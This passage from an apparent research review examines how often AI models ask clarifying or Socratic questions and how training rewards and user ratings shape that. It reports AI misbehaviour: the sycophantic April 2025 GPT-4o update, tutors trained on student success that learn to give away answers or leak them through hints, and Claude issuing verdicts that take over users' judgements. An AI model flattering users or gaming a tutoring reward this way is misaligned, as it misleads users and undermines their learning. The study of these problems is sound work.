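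Zhang and colleagues also tested language models as judges, which developers increasingly use to compare assistants. On ambiguous requests, the judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. On another benchmark, they found only six cases where one assistant had asked the user to clarify and its rival had answered, and the assistant that asked lost five of them. The judge may have been right to prefer replies that covered several meanings. For the student's poll, such a reply would be "about 400 for the whole town, or about 400 in each group if you want to compare them", which is almost as short as either answer alone and needs no second message. Zhang and colleagues had no human scores for the same replies, so they can't say whether users would have agreed with the judge. They also didn't run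 this test on the reward models used in training, which might score questions differently.

In a 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues examined how preference data reward agreement with the user. Such a reward is more likely to discourage Socratic questions that expose a user's mistake than clarifying questions, which don't contradict the user.

### How often newer assistants ask

In tests, newer models ask questions anywhere from never to most of the time, and much of that variation comes from what each test counts.

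In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models said yes for 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked for answers instead, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models seem to recognise far more ambiguity than they act on. However, most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to say yes. The study is weak evidence of a harmful habit, because the researchers had asked for an answer and a wrong guess about a film does the user very little harm.

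Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed necessary details from 400 questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model played the user and revealed a detail only if the assistant asked for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 had obtained all the missing details only about 12% of the time when they gave a final answer, compared with 21% for Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. On a separate set of vague tasks for AI agents, Gemini asked a question in 11.8% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 17.7% and Qwen in 64.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the set seems to have contained only 17 vague tasks. Gemini and GPT-4.1 would then differ by a single task, but both rates are low. When a stricter version of the test reserved the first turn for questions, Gemini asked in 12 of the 17 tasks, so it could evidently ask when the set-up required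 it.

The high *HumanAgencyBench* scores of GPT-5, GPT-5 (Thinking), Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 come from 500 simulated requests, each written to lack something crucial. The scores measure the quality of the responses, not just how often a model asks, and a response loses four points out of ten if its question misses the most important gap. Even so, the best model couldn't have scored 81% without asking most of the time. The habit may be fragile, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) scored 67% but did worse after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit or an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Companies routinely add such instructions when they build products on a model. Other models didn't show the same sensitivity on other behaviours, and the researchers leave open when it occurs.

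A wrong guess does more damage when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office work, with information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, when the answer may mean redoing much of it. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates could be out of date.

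*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models handled ambiguous requests correctly more than 70% of the time overall, but they asked too few questions as conversations grew longer, especially the smaller models.

A raw count of questions can hide whether a model asks when it should. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on conversations in which it had to work out which object the user meant. Before any training on the task, the model asked something in 51.9% of the conversations that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the user's cart, and it would have scored better by never asking. A count can also undervalue an assistant that handles ambiguity without asking. The coding scheme in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption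 and go ahead, and agents that show no sign of noticing the problem. A student who reads "Assuming you want one figure for the whole town, about 400" can catch a wrong guess at once, even though the assistant didn't ask a question.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled older logs of real chats with ChatGPT and Bing Chat and found that the assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. People playing the assistant in a comparison dataset asked at the same rate, so the rate alone looks normal. But users talking to an AI corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for those talking to a person. The researchers warn that the tasks differed, which makes direct comparison difficult, but these corrections suggest that the assistants needed to ask more than the people did.

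They then built a test from real requests, using a model that predicted from the request alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or ask for more. Seven assistants did the right thing on 96% of requests that needed no question, but on only 2% of those that needed one. The predictions used to label the requests were only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.61 where guessing scores 0.5, though the researchers kept only the correct predictions in which the model was most confident.

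Researchers have studied Socratic questions less. In *HumanAgencyBench*, simulated students asked for guidance on a problem and said they didn't want the answer. The average score was 33.5%, with GPT-5 at 43% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 62%. The typical response gave a detailed explanation or procedure and then stated the answer. Such a response fails to follow a plain request, so a user who asked for guidance would have good reason to rate it poorly.

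The gap has therefore narrowed for some assistants, mainly on single requests that obviously leave out needed information, but it remains for agents, long conversations and students who want to be guided.

### Whether approval training is the cause

Approval training can contribute to the gap, as the Llama and Mistral runs show for follow-up questions, but it no longer explains the gap by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained on people's preferences for years, and in that time their models went from rarely asking clarifying questions to asking them often, at least on *HumanAgencyBench*. *HumanAgencyBench* found no consistent link between the behaviours it measured and either greater capability or training to follow instructions. The companies must have changed either what they reward or something else in their training.

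Fine-tuning may be one cause. In the table above, Llama's largest drop in clarifications, from 3.0% to 2.2% of turns, came before any preference training, though the counts are again small. Only 11.8% of the sample conversations in UltraChat, the collection used for Mistral, had a question anywhere in the assistant's replies. In their 2025 paper, Shaikh and colleagues consider an even earlier stage, the first round of training. They cite evidence that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because the web has so many how-to articles.

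Training on checkable answers can also affect whether a model answers or holds back. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, rewarding it for declining the unanswerable ones and saying what was wrong or missing. Without a penalty for declining questions it could have answered, the model held back far too often and its accuracy fell sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of the accuracy. This one change to the reward greatly shifted the balance between answering and declining, even though user approval played no part in the training. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before replying, did no better than GPT-4o on the test built from real requests, with both scoring about 25%.

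Su and Cardie blame rewards for the lack of questions they observed, arguing that training favours whatever raters find helpful. They didn't test this by training a model on different rewards, but several other groups now have.

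## Training assistants to ask

If assistants ask too few questions because of how they are rewarded, a model trained on different rewards should ask more. That result would show that training can teach assistants to ask more questions, but it wouldn't explain why they asked too few before.

### Scoring what follows the question

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that raters undervalue questions because they judge one reply at a time. They scored each response by how the conversation ended instead:

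1. They took factual questions, many with several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. Someone who asks about "football", for example, may mean either of two sports.
2. A model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. A second model played each user and replied to each clarifying question, and the assistant then gave its answer.
4. Each response scored the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted.
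5. The scores decided which response in a pair counted as preferred, with ties going to the direct answer. The researchers then trained on the pairs with DPO.

In the poll example, the clarifying question scores higher because it satisfies all the students, while "about 400" satisfies 60% of them. The method scores each reply by its average outcome after one more exchange, instead of by counting votes. But the rule about ties does little to prevent needless questions. If 95% of the students wanted one figure for the whole town, asking would still score higher, by 100% to 95%. With the earlier penalty of 0.1 per question, answering would score higher, by 0.95 to 0.9.

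The researchers tried this on three small open models that could either ask a question or answer. Llama 2 asked about 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 56% after the new preference training. Llama 3 rose from 40% to 57% and Gemma from 43% to 61%. Their answers also matched what users wanted slightly better, by 0.9 to 4.3 points on a 100-point scale (F1).

These figures show that rewarding outcomes can bring questions back, but not that ordinary ratings had removed them, because the researchers didn't use ordinary ratings to train a model that could choose whether to ask. For models that always asked, they ranked the same candidate questions either by outcomes or with a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Ranking by outcomes led to final answers that scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher. The ordinary reward model was evidently poor at identifying useful questions,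 though the comparison slightly favored the outcome scores, which were based on correct answers that the reward model didn't have.

The models learned to ask more often but learned little about when to ask. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often at random. It was somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer would be right. Asking also raised scores on questions that had only one answer, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that clarification helps models find answers in general. But the simulated users already knew the correct answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it, subtler clues could have got through. A real person asking a factual question could not give such clues.

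### Learning when to ask from examples

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes action-based contrastive self-training, or ACT, which trains a model to choose between asking and answering. ACT starts from a dataset of conversations that records the right choice at each turn. The recorded response is the preferred example, and a large model writes a rejected one that makes the other choice. The model in training then writes its own response. If it answers where it should have asked, or the reverse, that response becomes the rejected example. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if the answer is right, and the rejected one if it is wrong.

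The ACT experiments started with Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B already trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, the two datasets from the grounding study. The main results measure how well the model chose between asking and answering, not how many questions it asked. With only 50 conversations about financial tables, ACT scored 82.2 out of 100 on that choice, compared with 69.0 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. Answers given after a clarifying question also scored higher with ACT (57.2 against 43.5), although the average over all conversations was almost the same (61.9 against 61.3). With 250 conversations, ACT's lead in choosing was smaller (89.6 against 86.9). On a reading comprehension task, ACT chose no better than fine-tuning once both had 100 conversations.

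Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the simulated later turns, the score for choosing whether to ask fell only from 82.2 to 81.4, but the score for answers after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. When they picked the preferred and rejected actions at random, the score for choosing fell to 63.2. So examples of good timing helped the model learn when to ask, and the simulated turns mostly helped it learn to use the user's reply. This counts somewhat against the idea that judging one reply at a time is the main obstacle, because a model can learn to ask from single replies if someone has marked where a question belongs.

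Zephyr's earlier preference training on UltraFeedback, which leans against questions, doesn't seem to have done lasting harm. After ACT, Zephyr was better at choosing whether to ask or answer than a plain Mistral model was (82.2 against 75.7).

### Rewarding the effect on later turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, didn't need examples of good timing. They gave each response the average reward of the conversations that could follow it:

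reward = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

A language model generates the conversations by playing the user for a few more turns, several times over. The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, so a question has to save the user more effort than it adds. Another model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One response supplied code that also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and another first asked about the user's preferences. The code scored higher with a model judging immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher on the look-ahead reward. In a document-editing task, the researchers trained one version of the same model on immediate rewards and another on look-ahead rewards. The look-ahead version produced better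 documents with less text to read. This is the most direct support for the theory in these experiments, though it measures the quality of the help and not the number of questions.

The baselines were Llama 3.1 8B as released and the same model with an instruction to ask questions. On coding problems, the trained model passed 13.0% of tests, the instructed model 11.0% and the model as released 9.3%. On hard mathematics problems, their scores were 16.5%, 12.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

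Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding on an unfamiliar task, answering questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. In the poll example, a needed question gained 0.3 on average and a needless one lost 0.1. At those values, the extra questions do more good than harm if more than about 14% of requests are ambiguous. Herlihy and colleagues estimate that 23% of chat requests lack something critical, which would make the extra questions helpful overall. They could do more harm than good if users can easily correct a wrong guess.

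In a study, 201 paid participants each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the untrained one. About 57% gave their document one of the top scores, compared with 39%. The instruction to ask questions, by contrast, made people about 6% slower than no instruction, and one participant complained that the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". A user of the trained model also complained about having to repeat information, but another praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of".

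This is good evidence against the idea that people simply dislike questions. It doesn't isolate the effect of questions, because the training also rewarded brevity and engagement. Every participant also had to exchange at least eight rounds of messages, so a question never delayed someone who wanted to leave after one answer. People may not think to request questions before they have seen them help. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, sorted 1,167 people in the PRISM dataset by the response style they said they wanted, and found too few who wanted clarifying questions to train a version of the assistant for them.

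### Deciding when a question is worth asking

Needless questions are the most common failure in these experiments, and in 2026 researchers tried to judge whether each question is worth asking instead of rewarding questions in general. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant does this during use by comparing the expected result of asking with that of acting. Other researchers build this comparison into training.

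A common measure is information gain, or how much a reply should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. If 60% of students mean A and 40% mean B, finding out which one a student means gives 0.97 bits of information. If the split is 95 to 5, it gives only 0.29. A threshold between those two values would let the assistant ask only where the question is useful, which the tie-breaking rule couldn't do.

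*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) says a question from an agent that uses software tools should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what the agent does next. The second condition matters because asking whether the student will poll by phone or online could yield a full bit of information without changing the sample size. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) separates the decision to ask from the quality of the question. When a user requests a figure from a financial table that covers both 2018 and 2019, for example, one part of the reward trains the model to ask, and another depends on whether the question recovers the missing year. Earlier methods that rewarded only the final outcome gave no separate credit for a well-aimed question.

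### Tutors that learn to hold back

All of this concerns clarifying questions, where a correct final answer is a fair measure of success. A tutor can reach that answer by simply stating it. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured how strong that temptation is. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor a simulated student, another language model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. After each conversation the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor received

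reward = share of correct attempts − λ (if a judge rejects the conversation)

The judges, also language models, rejected conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer or helped badly. The penalty λ sets how much a rejection counts against the tutor.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
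| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google) | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

With no penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave answers away. The reward was based on the student's success, not on user approval, and the easiest way to earn it was to tell the student what to write. The formula also shows why a tutor trained with a small penalty still gives some answers away. Suppose hints lead the student to the right answer 30% of the time and stating the answer works every time. Stating it then earns an extra 0.7 on average, so the tutor does worse by stating it only if the penalty λ is above 0.7. Models trained with low penalties also asked "questions" that gave away part of the answer, such as what 2 + 3 makes at the last step.

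The higher success rates in the table aren't evidence of more learning, because the simulated student attempts the problem with the conversation still in view and its parameters never change. If the researchers had deleted the conversation first, the closest thing to an unaided test, every tutor in the table would have scored a gain of zero. A simulated student also can't forget the material by next week or switch to another chatbot. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a single student model, did not test their tutor on real students, and acknowledge that measuring learning takes a delayed test on new problems. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of this research, calls the dependence on a believable simulated student the most overlooked problem in the field, since it affects how researchers train and judge tutors.

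### Answers that leak through hints

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its replies. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university programming courses that has eight levels of help, from encouragement to a complete solution. The middle levels include a leading question and a description of the approach in words. Before each reply, ordinary program code sets the highest level allowed. The limit depends on the student's record of mastered topics and not on the student's message, so pleading can't raise it. A filter then removes forbidden code, and a second model checks risky replies and can have the tutor rewrite them.

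Pisan defines success by four tests. No complete solution may reach a student, and no one may pass a built-in exam by trickery. Under pressure, at least 95% of replies must stay within the limit. The checks may force rewrites of at most 5% of replies to students who are honestly stuck, because students will go back to an ordinary chatbot if the tutor refuses too much.

The early versions failed: they kept within the limit about 77% of the time, and the checks forced rewrites of 43% of the replies to honest students. As Pisan fixed each fault, a subtler one appeared. The tutor stopped giving whole solutions but supplied code with a few blanks. When it could no longer write code, it told the student in words that a "less than or equal" sign should be "less than", which left the student nothing to work out. The final version passed all four tests, but each run used only about two dozen scripted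 messages, and Pisan had used the same scripts to guide the repairs. Even if the messages had been new, zero failures in 24 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. Pisan makes no claim about learning and plans a trial with a delayed test that students take without the tutor.

### Students who want questions and students who don't

A tutor that never gives away answers can still annoy many students. Shen and colleagues trained two versions of one model, one that explains and one that asks questions. They used simulated students who preferred one or the other and reacted accordingly. Each student's next message served as feedback on the tutor's last one, and success meant that the student didn't object. A separate component, the router, read the conversation and picked a version for each turn.

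| Replies without an objection | Students who prefer explanations | Students who prefer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that explains | 81.9% | 68.3% |
| Tutor that asks | 62.3% | 84.1% |
| Router picks the tutor | 80.6% | 83.5% |

If more than about 45% of students preferred explanations, a developer who had to choose one tutor on these figures would get fewer objections by choosing the one that explains. Students who wanted questions would not get them, like the 40% in the poll example. Choosing a tutor for each student avoids most of that loss, but when a student's preference changed during a lesson, the router failed to switch before the lesson ended in about a third of cases.

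The researchers had instructed the simulated students who liked questions to complain about ones that didn't make them think, such as being asked what stood out to them or something they had already answered. This is sensible, since a tutor can ask more questions without making the student do any work. When the researchers trained only on replies that needed improvement, the questioning tutor asked slightly more often (86% of turns instead of 82%) and drew fewer complaints about repetition.

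But the method gives students the kind of teaching they like. Shen and colleagues warn that satisfaction in their simulation isn't evidence of human learning, and for real students, satisfaction and learning could diverge. A student who objects to questions because they are hard may gain the most from them, and a tutor trained on those objections would learn to stop asking.

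## Ratings and usage records from deployed assistants

The simulated students complained about questions because they were instructed to. Real users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down for their own reasons, and developers collect many of these ratings. Anthropic has published a large analysis of them. It covers conversations in which Claude may have taken over a judgement that belonged to the user, which is a broader topic than asking questions.

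### How often Claude takes over a judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects, whether or not it did.

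They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary:

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
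| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which makes up about 40% of use. These rates are approximate because, although over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

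Users in these conversations typically asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Claude told them. Anthropic describes people giving up their own judgement voluntarily, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". If someone going through a difficult time asks whether their partner is manipulative, for example, Claude can say yes, or it can ask what happened and what the person wants from the relationship. On the researchers' scale, helping users clarify their own values has no disempowerment potential, so a question would often have kept a conversation from being a problem. A balanced answer would have done so too, and the researchers didn't count how often Claude asked questions.

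The study also leaves out most loss of skill, so its results are relevant to the critics' worry about judgement but provide almost no evidence about their worry about skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, which they don't consider disempowering. A student who can no longer work out a sample size wouldn't count either, unless the loss left them unable to see their situation accurately or act on their values.

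### Ratings before and after regret

The researchers ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The pattern was also consistent across subject areas, so it isn't just that users rate conversations about some subjects, such as relationships, more generously.

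The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. Conversations that showed distorted actions or value judgements of this sort were rated well below the baseline. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated their conversations above the baseline. Most of them expressed no regret and apparently never found out that they were wrong.

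The method partly explains the drop in ratings, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just told Claude that it made them do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The contrast with false beliefs is more informative. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers gave more accurate ratings once they had seen what they bought. Among Claude's users, too, ratings of bad help fell when people saw the consequences and stayed high when they didn't. A student who never finds out that a direct answer hurt their learning is like the users who didn't see the consequences.

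Several things limit what the higher ratings can show. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and Anthropic expects unusually good and unusually bad conversations to be overrepresented. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. No one showed the same users a reply that left the decision to them, for comparison. People who ask for a verdict and get one may be pleased mainly because Claude did as they asked, and some might have been just as pleased with a good question.

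Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and whether this disempowers them depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patients consider their interest. If users would still endorse handing over a decision after thinking about it, the thumbs-up is accurate and a question from the assistant would have been a nuisance.

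Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers don't know why. Newer Claude models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have left fewer ordinary failures for people to complain about. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined across model generations, so sycophancy alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

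### Whether a reward model passes the ratings on

Users' clicks affect an assistant's behaviour only if they influence its training. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model (they call it a preference model) about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by ending with a user asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged whether each reply was disempowering. It counted a direct verdict on a moral question as disempowering, but not a reply that pointed the user back to their own values.

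The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which means taking N replies and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N imitates training that pushes harder for a high score. Suppose 40% of the replies to some prompt are disempowering. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to whether a reply is disempowering, the best of four will be disempowering 40% of the time. If it always scores disempowering replies below the others, one will be chosen only when all four are disempowering, or 2.6% of the time. If it always scores them above the others, one will be chosen 87% of the time.

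With the real reward model, much as with the indifferent one, the rate of disempowering replies did not change substantially as N rose. This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' second step, in which training reproduces whatever users rate highly. Users tended to rate the flagged conversations higher, but this reward model did not strongly favour disempowering replies. It did not reliably discourage them either, so a developer who wanted fewer would have to train for that specifically.

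The average could be near indifference even if the reward model scored verdicts much higher on some prompts and restraint much higher on others, because the differences would cancel out. The judge was also noisy, sometimes classifying identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", which does little to return a decision to the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

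On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in which it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward. By the company's account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

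The company believes that the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1 as before, a model that starts out flattering half the time does so about 5% of the time after training on the primary signal alone. Adding the thumbs signal at half weight raises that to 38%, and adding it at full weight raises it to 88%. Only the weight on the thumbs signal differs between these cases. The thumbs signal may still be useful for most other purposes, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

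User approval also failed as a safety check. Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when such user tests look good.

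The episode is strong evidence that an approval signal can do harm in a widely used product, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data in particular did. The update made several changes, including to how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolated each one or report any effect on the questions the model asked. A thumbs signal could easily affect questions and flattery differently. ChatGPT's buttons sit under individual replies, so a user who is grateful for a good question will probably rate the answer that came after it. The question may get few ratings, except from people it annoyed.

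### Study modes and written specifications

For students, developers have mostly responded by adding optional modes that ask questions. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and later opened it to other users. ChatGPT's study mode followed in July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. In study mode, ChatGPT asks about the student's level and goals, then works through the problem with hints and questions. OpenAI built the mode by writing instructions for its existing models. It warned that this would make the mode inconsistent at times and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

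Some students in Shen and colleagues' experiment wanted explanations and others wanted questions. A switch is a simple way to accommodate both. The student with the poll can turn study mode on before the statistics exam and off when the poll is due. But students can also turn it off as soon as a question gets hard, and those who would gain most from it may never turn it on. Ratings from study mode come from people who chose to be questioned, so a high score wouldn't show that other users would like the same treatment.

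The developers' written specifications set the behaviour for everyone else. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 says that when a request is ambiguous, the assistant should usually give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask for clarification where appropriate. It should be more cautious when it is acting as an agent and a misunderstanding could do irreversible damage. For the poll, this favours an answer with a stated assumption over a bare question. The same version warns against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from relying on it to think.

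Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals more directly with intellectual reliance. Its test is whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can then just supply it. But this changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest. The constitution also says that stopping for an answer can take a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out by itself, and it suggests finding a way to ask a person while Claude keeps working.

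Neither document makes Socratic questions the default. Under Anthropic's test, the right reply to "How many people do I need to survey?" depends on whether Claude knows about the exam, which the student may not have mentioned. Claude could find out by asking why they want to know, but many people would find that question strange when they had only wanted a number.

### Which feedback students rate as helpful

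AI course tutors provide more specific records, because the students all work on the same problems and are there to learn. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 submissions to an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*. Whenever a student's code failed a test, a tutor based on GPT-4 wrote feedback. Students rated the feedback on about 38% of submissions. Another model labelled each message for qualities such as locating the mistake or revealing the answer, and the researchers estimated how each quality affected the odds of a "helpful" rating, holding the others constant.

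Correct and relevant guidance, such as a hint or an explanation, raised the odds by about 42%. Identifying the student's mistake lowered them by about 41%, which the researchers take to mean that students are less satisfied when feedback only points out what is wrong. This second result is fragile because it depends on the few messages that didn't identify a mistake. The effect was also small and statistically insignificant when the researchers left out their measures of how students used the feedback.

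If the critics are right, students should have rated the tutor lower for withholding answers. The estimate points that way, with odds about 19% lower, but the margin of error runs from a 41% drop to a 13% rise. The tutors revealed the answer in only about 2% of messages, which is too few to show whether the critics are right.

The course used a different version of the tutor in each of the two years. The 2024 version revealed answers in about 6% of messages. The 2025 version, which first checked the code against a list of common misconceptions, revealed them in 0.35%, and students rated it higher. Withholding answers may not be the reason, since the students were different and the 2025 version's feedback was better targeted, but students evidently can be satisfied without being given the answer.

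This result supports hints, but it supports questions only indirectly, because Niousha and colleagues had no label for questions and their category of guidance includes plain explanations. The rating scale also favoured quick results, since its top option was "helpful, all fixed". When the 2025 tutor revealed an answer, students correctly applied 79% of the suggestions they used, compared with 53% otherwise, probably because they were copying. All the measured qualities together barely improved the prediction of a student's rating, so ratings depend mostly on other factors, perhaps how hard the problem was or how late the student was working.

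### When students want the answer

Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, recorded what students asked of a tutor explicitly instructed to be Socratic. Over one semester, 309 students in a cybersecurity course at Arizona State University sent it 142,526 messages while trying to break into practice systems. The tutor, based on GPT-4o, could see their files and commands but not the solutions.

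Only 3.5% of the messages asked outright for the full solution. About a third asked the tutor to check or fix something, and 8% asked it to explain a concept or the challenge. The 3.5% figure somewhat understates the demand for direct answers, because another 17% of messages asked how to carry out a step or requested code. A student who asks how to send a web request with a particular header also wants a direct answer, but to a smaller question. That is fine if the course is about finding security holes and the header is a detail.

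Requests for the solution were also concentrated in certain conversations. About a fifth of conversations with at least four student messages included one. The researchers divided these longer conversations into two styles. In *proactive* conversations, students tended to begin with a focused question or their own attempt. In *reactive* ones, they tended to begin confused, then pasted in code and errors for the tutor to interpret. Students asked for the solution in a quarter of reactive conversations, compared with 12% of proactive ones. They asked more than once in 11% of reactive conversations and 2% of proactive ones. When the tutor refused, students in reactive conversations often asked again, with growing frustration.

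Students in proactive conversations completed at least as many challenges in every part of the course, and the gap reached about 14 percentage points on the most advanced material. The researchers can't tell whether the style helped or whether stronger students adopted it. If the second explanation is partly right, the students who most resented the tutor's questions were often the most lost. Bjork and Bjork's warning about difficulties that learners lack the background to overcome would apply to them, and some may have needed an explanation. In the end-of-semester survey, students valued the tutor's constant availability but said it became less useful as the material got harder. The share of students who used it fell from about 90% in the second module to 59% in the last.

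The course rules forbade other AI tools, though the researchers couldn't check whether students obeyed. When students can choose, some pick an assistant that asks them fewer questions. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"), summarises a *Nature* report on the experience of Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yan had found that an AI agent could do all the assignments in an online university course and even join the discussions, which convinced him that teaching students to reason for themselves was more important than ever. But some students avoided AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers, because this took longer than using ChatGPT, which just gave them the answer.

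The summary doesn't include the number of students who did this, so it can't show that most people dislike Socratic questions. It does suggest that developers would face pressure to limit questions even if they stopped training on approval, because a company whose assistant asks too many can lose users to one whose assistant doesn't. It also suggests that ratings are harder to interpret for any tutor that students are free to abandon. Students who can't stand the questions stop using the tutor and stop rating it, so its ratings could be excellent because the students who would have rated it badly have left.

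## Difficulty, learning and satisfaction in experiments without AI

Ratings can't show whether students who dropped a questioning tool for ChatGPT made a mistake, because they don't measure how much the questions would have taught them. Psychologists and education researchers faced the same problem in ordinary teaching long before chatbots. Some of their experiments measured both how much people learned and how much they thought they had learned, and the two often differed.

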